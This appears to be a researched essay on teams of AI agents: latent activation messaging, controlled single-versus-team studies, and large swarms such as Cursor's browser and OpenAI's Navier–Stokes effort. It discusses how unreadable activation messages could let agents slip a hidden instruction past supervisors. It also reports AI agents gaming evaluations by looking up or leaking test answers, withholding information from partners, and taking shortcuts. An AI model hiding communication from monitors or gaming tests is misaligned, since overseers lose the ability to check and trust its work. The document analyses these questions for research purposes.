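| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On the competition problems, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Perhaps any mathematical message helps the model do mathematics. Each row covers only 40 to 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the smaller model seemed to use the messages' content. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, and reports evidence that the messages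 affect the receiver.

An exact copy of an agent's working memory also preserves its mistakes. If the billing agent has wrongly concluded that the database is at fault, the copy will pass on that conclusion along with everything that made it seem plausible. Another agent that had seen only the error log might have reached a different conclusion.

### Models with different weights

Different models may use activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers can have different effects. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) notes that such models need a learned mapping from one's activations to the other's. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) makes a similar point about key-value caches, which copies of one model can share directly.

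Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt at translation in *Cache-to-Cache*. They trained a small network to convert one model's cached keys and values into a form that a second model could use, without changing either model. Both models read the same question, and the network adds the converted cache to the second model's own.

The main receiver was Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. With Qwen2.5 0.5B as the sender, it averaged 48.0% on four multiple-choice tests using Cache-to-Cache and 42.6% when the sender wrote an analysis in words. On one of the tests, Cache-to-Cache took 0.45 seconds per question. The text method took 1.6 seconds, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens one after another.

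Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra processing rather than from the other model. Fu and colleagues trained the receiver by itself on the same data, and it averaged 41.5%. When they used Qwen3 0.6B as both sender and receiver, the score was 46.4%. So about three quarters of the gain over ordinary training appeared without a second model, though using a different model as the sender still added something.

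Translation can also fail badly. When the converted cache replaced the receiver's own instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to 20.7%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Ramesh and Li passed activations from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B without translation. The pair scored 74% on questions about public relations, compared with 63% for a text debate, but only 64% on school mathematics, compared with 75% for the debate.

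This is a problem for Patel's firm if its copies learn on the job by changing their weights. Liu says that models trained further from the same base have close but not identical activations. Small differences might do little harm, but specialists whose activations differed a lot would probably need translators. If each pair needed a translator for each direction, ten specialists would need 90. Fu and colleagues say that avoiding this growth in the number of translators is still an open problem. The firm could keep the weights identical and store what each copy learns as text, but it would then give up the kind of learning that Patel thinks notes can't replace.

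### Messages that people can't read

A supervisor can read a written message between two agents and stop them if they are planning something harmful, but a list of activations looks like random numbers to a person. Someone could also alter a cache on its way between agents without leaving a readable trace. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that would reveal such changes.

Developers already rely on being able to read what models write as they reason. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, checking this written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and final answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

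That safeguard is weakening even without wordless messages. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If agents write down less of their reasoning, the messages between them become more useful for detecting misbehaviour. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into testing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Losing readable messages would make monitoring and investigation especially difficult in a team of agents.

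LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that turns the agents' wordless reasoning into text. Ramesh and Li suggest interpreting a message by the beliefs it produces in a model that receives it, and Liu favours sending a short readable statement along with the activations. These partial remedies give people only an approximate account of what the agents exchanged. For example, a planner could write "check the database" while its activations also carried an instruction for the next agent to hide the result, and the supervisor would need a reliable way to notice the mismatch.

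There is no public evidence that any released frontier system communicates this way. The experiments described here used teams of two to five agents and open models with at most 14 billion weights, partly because outside researchers can't access the activations of models offered only through an API. The companies that run those models can, so a leading lab could already try this in private. Serving software such as vLLM lets copies of a model reuse the stored keys and values of a shared opening text, but this only avoids repeated computation and doesn't carry messages between agents.

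## Controlled comparisons of one agent and many

A team of agents usually produces more tokens than a single agent, so it may do better because of the extra computation and not the teamwork. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by giving teams and single agents the same model, tools, instructions and computing budget. They compared 260 configurations, combining five ways of organising the work, six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but individual results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

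### Five ways to organise the work

A preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the five structures. The teams typically had three working agents.

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything in sequence, with all of it in one context.
- **Independent:** the agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their answers together without checking them.
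- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides up the task, reads the results and can send the agents back for more, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task as equals for three rounds and try to agree on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also message each other.

These are the average success rates for three of the structures:

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised |
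|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66%) and online searches (35%).

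Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while a second follows news about regulators and a third works out the effect on the business. Crafting tasks can't be split this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in position and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, though only the third was needed.

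The team's coordination used tokens from the same budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, or about 3,600 words. A single agent took about 7 turns, with about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team took 44 turns, with about 110. This explains how teams could do so much worse than one agent, whereas under Amdahl's law extra workers at worst make no difference.

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer in decentralised teams, and in centralised teams it gained less and less beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. By the fitted curve, ten agents would need about 157 turns, 22 times as many as a single agent, and the same 4,800 tokens would allow only about 30 per turn.

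A fixed token budget is a harder test for teams than the conditions in Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion, where each extra copy adds tokens. A team could lose to a single agent under a fixed budget and still have a parallelisation exponent (λ) well above zero. But a laboratory with a fixed number of processors has to choose between running more copies and letting each copy think more, and Kim and colleagues made the right comparison for that choice.

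### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. It comes from a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In the formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

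The exact position of the threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% range for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the point of zero benefit could be some way below the average score or well above it. The second number is also uncertain. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 independent experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the second number rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not statistically significant. The single agent's score still significantly predicted performance in general, but this may largely be because tests that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

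The threshold has better support from two benchmarks added after the preprint, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). But each combination covered only 20 tasks, and the margin of error was typically 20 percentage points either way.

The whole formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results. A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The formula is more useful for ranking the five structures than for predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of configurations that were not used to fit it. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it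 predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, and they were best for none.

The preprint, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, made stronger claims. It gave an R² of 0.513 and presented its findings as "quantitative scaling principles", while the journal version calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The preprint also reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. The fuller version explains that this figure is an estimate of the extra work that errors cause, based on records of the agents' steps. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

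Even the main message changed between the preprint's announcement and the journal article. Kim and Liu (2026) announced the preprint for Google in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, writing that smarter models "accelerate" the need for agent teams, as long as the structure is right. The journal article's title suggests nearly the opposite.

### Searching for flaws in software

Kim and colleagues' budgets were tiny compared with those of agents in real use. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents all received the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

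With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned to a different section of the code. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000.

Most of that difference may not come from cooperation. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each program, but the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of its finds were outside those directories. If we count only flaws in the core directories, the swarm found roughly 133, at about 200,000 tokens each. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis, which seems fair because the independent agents' 21 finds are too few to measure their rate precisely.

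The adjustment may also slightly understate the swarm's efficiency, because the 200,000 still includes the tokens it used outside the core directories. If it used half of its tokens there, it needed about 100,000 per core flaw after all. A cleaner experiment would let the independent agents search anywhere. It would also include one agent working alone for the full 27 million tokens, since both of Anthropic's methods used many agents.

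Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. If every flaw in the core directories had been equally easy to find, this overlap would imply a total of 133 × 21/12, or about 230. The real total is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easier flaws. Having so many left to find would help explain why the swarm kept finding new ones at a nearly constant rate. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such teams to do better than uncoordinated searches in future.

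### Building a game

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't hinder the others, but programmers working on the same software depend on each other constantly. Anthropic tested this kind of work by having teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference.

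Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the common version of the program. (Merging here means combining code, not weights.) It also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written.

| Models | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and a falling share as teams grew | Worked on the same files, often in conflict |
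| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In teams of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by hardly working together, each keeping mostly to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared files and merged most of its work.

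More sharing isn't obviously better. Human programmers deliberately divide large programs into parts so that people don't have to edit the same files. Sharing matters most when the work can't be divided cleanly, which is often the case in a new research project. Sonnet 5's agents had learned to combine their work, but all of the finished games were bad, so they don't settle whether more sharing is better. The games didn't run at a speed suited to people, and players would have struggled to understand the controls.

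Other experiments with current models are also discouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two programming models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from their partners although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results.

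### Training models to work in teams

If current models cooperate poorly, it may be partly because developers mostly trained them to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) argued that this would change. At the time, developers usually organised teams of agents through long written instructions. Anthropic's research assistant, for example, gave its agents fixed roles and had rules for how many to start. The assistant beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens.

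Epoch AI compared such instructions to the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. It expected the same to happen with teamwork, because an agent in the middle of a task has more information about how to divide it than a developer writing rules in advance. It said it would not be surprised if the next year or two brought major announcements of models trained to coordinate.

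One came five months later, in January 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a successor to the trillion-weight model described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey published that May, lists K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer had openly described training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The orchestrator could start as many as 100 helpers.

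According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the helpers' weights fixed. If a team gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the plan was bad or a helper made a mistake, and fixed helpers make the plan's effect easier to see. The orchestrator's reward was

reward = a × (helpers started) + b × (subtasks finished) + quality of the result

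The first term stops the orchestrator from settling into doing everything itself. The second discourages it from starting many helpers with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced a and b to zero, so by the end only the result counted.

Moonshot also limited the time a task could take, measured in "critical steps". At each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest helper. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three helpers, which take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage has 21 critical steps. Adding a fourth helper with a new 10-step job wouldn't change that number, but splitting the 20-step job equally between two helpers would reduce it to 11. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide the longest piece of work.

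| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Collecting many facts (WideSearch) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own tests for swarms | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew from 3 times as fast to 4.5 times as the target score rose.

A single K2.5 agent achieved most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp just by using its context better. It discarded old material whenever its context filled up and scored 74.9, a gain of 14.3 points. Much of the benefit of helpers may be that each has a fresh context and returns only what matters. That is still useful, and the swarm finished in fewer critical steps. But critical steps measure time rather than total computation, so the comparison doesn't show that the swarm did better with the same number of tokens.

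Moonshot released a successor, K2.6, in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* raises the limits to 300 helpers and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, but still gives a speed-up of about 4.5 times. This suggests that a higher limit is not enough by itself, though the extra 200 helpers may still add something, since the two models may have been tested on different tasks. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators and also found that K2.5 ran more helpers at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but saved no more time, because the time saved depends on whether the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

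K2.5's training also covers only part of cooperation. The orchestrator learned to delegate, but the helpers didn't learn to negotiate, share files or correct each other, all of which Anthropic's agents had to do to build a game.

### Stronger models and larger budgets

Teams of agents may remain useful as models improve, because whether a model passes the 45% threshold depends as much on the difficulty of the task as on the model. A better model may pass 45% on today's benchmarks, but people will then give it harder work, on which it may succeed only 10% of the time. Success rates on frontier research problems are nearly always in that range.

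The newer models that Kim and colleagues tested separately still benefited from teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model with the best score alone gained the least, which is consistent with the threshold.

Some teamwork skills can improve abruptly. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so splitting the facts between agents still reduced accuracy, but far less with Mythos 5. Forecasts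 based on the weaker models would have greatly underestimated how well Mythos 5 did.

This makes it risky to extend any of these curves to future systems, which weakens both Naam's argument from today's teams and the more optimistic forecasts. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier in the main study, did not tune the instructions for each model, and stopped at nine agents. They note that the results could change if agents exchanged activations directly, since much of the overhead they measured comes from putting everything into words.

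The size of the token budget may matter even more. With 4,800 tokens, one agent can easily keep the whole task in its context. The 27 million tokens that Anthropic's swarm used would fill Kimi K3's million-token context about 26 times. At that scale, a single agent also has to divide its work by writing notes and starting again with an empty context, so it faces many of the same losses as a team and takes much longer.

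*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (October 2026) describes a physics experiment that comes closer to the conditions of real research. Agents searched for ways to enlarge an energy gap that helps stabilise an exotic state of matter. In all six searches with fixed limits, the swarm overtook the better of two isolated agents within hours. In a separate run with 48 agents, one fitted a model to all the agents' results and used it to improve on a second agent's best design, which a third then used as the starting point for its own search. Isolated agents can't build on each other's work like this. But the swarms were larger than the pairs they beat, with five agents in one case, so some of their lead may have come from making more attempts.

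## What teams of hundreds or thousands of agents have achieved

Few controlled experiments have used more than a hundred agents. In 2026, companies and universities used hundreds or thousands of them on real projects, including a web browser, a famous mathematics problem and searches through biological data. The organisers mostly wanted results, so they seldom checked whether fewer agents could have done as well.

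### A web browser in a week

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single program. Cursor first gave all the agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. The file had a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Only the agent holding the lock could change the file, and the others had to wait.

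Agents often kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Even when the lock worked properly, 20 agents got only about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Amdahl's law predicts this result if 30 to 47% of the job has to be done in sequence. The programming itself probably required much less sequential work than that, but waiting for the file added to it. At those percentages, even a thousand agents would have done at most a little over three times as much as one.

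Lin's team then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, but its change failed if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the hard parts. They worked for long periods without making progress.

The team solved most of these problems by giving the agents different roles:

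- **Planners** study the program and create tasks. They can start further planners for particular parts of it.
- **Workers** each take one task, finish it and add the code to the shared version. They don't coordinate with other workers.
- **A judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle then makes a fresh start.

Under this arrangement, a planner can assign a hard task that no worker would have chosen, and a worker can ignore hundreds of colleagues. Lin also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved code conflicts, but it delayed the other agents, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

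With this system, agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Critics soon noticed that the project was failing its own automatic checks and had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison followed them and got a working browser, which he described in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). It displayed Google's homepage and his own site mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name, unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. He had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and this was about the quality he had in mind, though he didn't expect it to compete with Chrome any time soon.

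A browser suits this kind of team better than most large programs do, because public standards describe in detail what it should do. The agents had copies of several of these standards, so the planners didn't have to decide much about the product.

Lin says only that the agents used "trillions of tokens". If 500 agents had each written 100 tokens a second nonstop for a week, they would have produced about 30 billion, so most of the total must be text the agents read, probably including the same parts of the program many times.

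Lin found that the choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.2 stayed focused on very long tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. But he thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them. One of the most immediately useful results he reports came from a single long-running agent, which made part of a Cursor product render video 25 times faster.

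### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and keeps speeding up while its energy stays finite. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

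OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI gave every open Millennium problem, and a few others, to groups of agents. Some groups tried to show that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to show the opposite. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, which concerns the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity (internal friction).
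3. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a better-trained version of the model when one became available.
4. The groups explored different approaches. OpenAI then used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents, guided by these ideas, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.
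6. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

The Lean check meant that nobody had to trust the agents' own judgement of their work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that translating the 166-page proof by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page. This depends on his guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The 17 hours are elapsed time, and OpenAI doesn't mention how many agents worked in parallel, so the saving in total labour may be smaller than the two figures suggest.

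Across the whole Navier–Stokes effort, agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about three messages an hour. If every message had a single recipient, at most about one in 18 of the team's 50 million pairs ever communicated directly. The agents therefore avoided most of the overhead that grows with the number of pairs, and they depended on a summary arranged by OpenAI to share ideas between groups.

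OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, although the cost of running the unreleased model isn't public. If the agents behind the Euler result wrote at the same average speed, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost around $37,000 at that price.

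The proof also led to a dispute over credit. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working towards the same problem for about a year with help from Claude and Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity when a force acts on the fluid, a result that Scientific American calls a key step towards Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that it later traced to the two mathematicians. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of their progress and adopted their method. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked a second time whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions.

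OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, whereas its agents solved the version without one. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though Scientific American reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The rumours at least encouraged OpenAI to spend millions of dollars looking for a proof, which is a reason not to credit the result entirely to the swarm.

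### Searching biological data

Biological databases are easier to divide among agents than a proof, because the agents can do most of the reading in any order. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research used this approach on data from mouse brains. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which record how more than 7.7 million cells responded to the loss of 1,947 genes associated with disease.

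EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes a team of 1,946 agents, all running a model called GPT-Rosalind, that each analysed one part of the data. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), the agents examined how cells had reacted, searched the scientific literature for explanations, and combined their findings in a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. In one case, the loss of a gene called Dctn1 was associated with greater activity in genes that help make cholesterol. The researchers suggested that cholesterol transport might play a part in the death of nerve cells, but they would still have to test this idea in the laboratory.

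The analysis took 32 minutes. The researchers estimate, from assumed reading times, that a person would need between several months and a year. If all the agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they worked about 1,040 hours in total, which would take one agent about 43 days at the same speed.

This project did include a comparison with a single agent. Experts read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote which. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. But they were judging qualities such as novelty and supporting evidence, and nobody yet knows whose explanations are right. In the largest task, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. The single agent probably read far less, so the experts may have been comparing a large amount of computation with a small one.

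In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*,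 2026).

If Mestre's explanation is right, the number of agents was less important. A much smaller team might have found this enzyme if somebody who knew the field had already narrowed the search to a promising family. If the agents instead chose where to look by themselves, 950 of them could search far more in a day than a few could.

Scientific Computing World's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech* describes a system of specialised agents, organised like a biotechnology company, that can analyse tens of thousands of clinical trials. With 37,000 agents, each may handle only a trial or two, which is closer to sorting many documents than to solving one hard problem together.

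### A community of artificial scientists

In the projects so far, people set a goal for the whole team of agents. A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv was closer to ordinary science. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. People chose the topics and provided hardware and budgets, but weren't supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly about small language models.

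The agents shared their work through a common server and 229 chat rooms, and kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in twelve weeks, or ten per agent, so they worked together much less closely than OpenAI's group did.

The agents were good at checking results if they could run the code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the journal's referees read only the text of 16 flawed papers, they caught the flaw in 11, but they then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly described the limitation.

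Reading the code worked better. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent that edited the journal inspected the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the correct answers, and another replaced failed attempts with them. After a warning from the editor, a different agent checked its own paper, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the measured accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

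The agents were worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of 552 summaries of experiments that found no significant effect, they treated the result as proof that no effect existed. They also mistook thousands of errors from an overloaded service for a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

They had fewer new ideas than human researchers. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted:

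| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and would have rejected many human ones. Two AI judges also compared the agents' work blind with 202 human preprints that no conference had selected. They rated the agents' work only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour. The advantage in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

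The larger worry for Patel's collective brain is that the agents didn't build much on one another's work. Their chains of citations were no longer than expected by chance. In experiments, agents who could see the others' scores also tended to follow whoever took an early lead, and explored less. OpenAI may have avoided this in the Navier–Stokes effort by having its groups try different approaches for a while before sharing ideas.

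### Numbers and the strength of the model

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work a team did. Multiplying it by the running time gives a rough estimate of agent-hours, on the assumption that every agent worked throughout:

| Project | Agents | Time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-cell data | 1,946 | 32 minutes | 1,040 |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | 5,000 |
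| Enzyme search | about 950 | 21 hours | 20,000 |
| Web browser | hundreds (here 500) | about a week | 84,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 |

The brain-cell team was almost 20 times as large as the Euler team but used about a fifth of the agent time. The amount an agent can achieve in an hour also depends on its model. The Euler agents ran on a model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and a hundred of them solved an important open problem in about two days.

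None of these projects is known to have compared teams of different sizes using the same model and the same total computation, as Kim and colleagues did on a small scale. Cursor came close to testing how a team's organisation affects its results when it got poor results from equal agents and good ones from planners and workers. But Lin doesn't report how much a smaller team with the same roles would have achieved.

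The Navier–Stokes effort is especially hard to interpret because, within four days, OpenAI added agents, gave them the Euler solution, pooled their ideas and improved the model. Brown, who works at OpenAI, thinks using many agents deserves less than 10% of the credit. This is an informed guess, and OpenAI has published no run with a smaller team that could confirm it.

Ord's estimate of the parallelisation exponent, λ, suggests how much the number of agents may have contributed. If λ were 0.6 for a team this large, 10,000 agents would do as well as one agent that worked about 250 times as long as each of them. That agent would have needed two and a half years to find the proof, but it would have written about 3.3 billion tokens instead of 130 billion. On these figures, OpenAI paid about 40 times as much to get the answer in days, and a takeoff would need that kind of speed. But Ord's measurements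 come from much smaller teams, and a single agent might have become stuck on a bad approach and never found the proof.

A more practical test would be to run 1,000 agents for 37 days, which is the same number of agent-hours. But models now improve so fast that the smaller team's model would be out of date before the run finished. OpenAI replaced its model during a run of less than four days. For some problems, it may be cheaper to wait a few weeks for a better model than to run thousands of extra agents.

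Large numbers alone were not enough, even with this model. OpenAI's agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on the other problems, more than they used for Navier–Stokes, but the company reported no solution to another Millennium problem. Those agents had less time, because OpenAI moved many of them to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising. People made that decision after seeing what a hundred agents had done, and it may have mattered as much as the ten thousand agents that followed.

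## Whether copies share the same mistakes and the same goals

OpenAI's agents could fail thousands of times on Navier–Stokes because they needed only one correct proof, and software could recognise it. Most decisions in a company or a laboratory can't be checked this way. If a manager asks a thousand copies which experiment to run next, their combined judgement is much better than one copy's only if they tend to make different mistakes. The copies in Patel's automated firm also need to share the same goals as each other and their owners. Recent experiments suggest that copies are more alike in their mistakes, and less alike in their goals, than Patel assumes in his essay.

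### How correlation limits a crowd

Suppose N copies each estimate how many days a training run will take. Each copy's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If we add up the estimates, the variance of the total contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², because every copy pairs with every other. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

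σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

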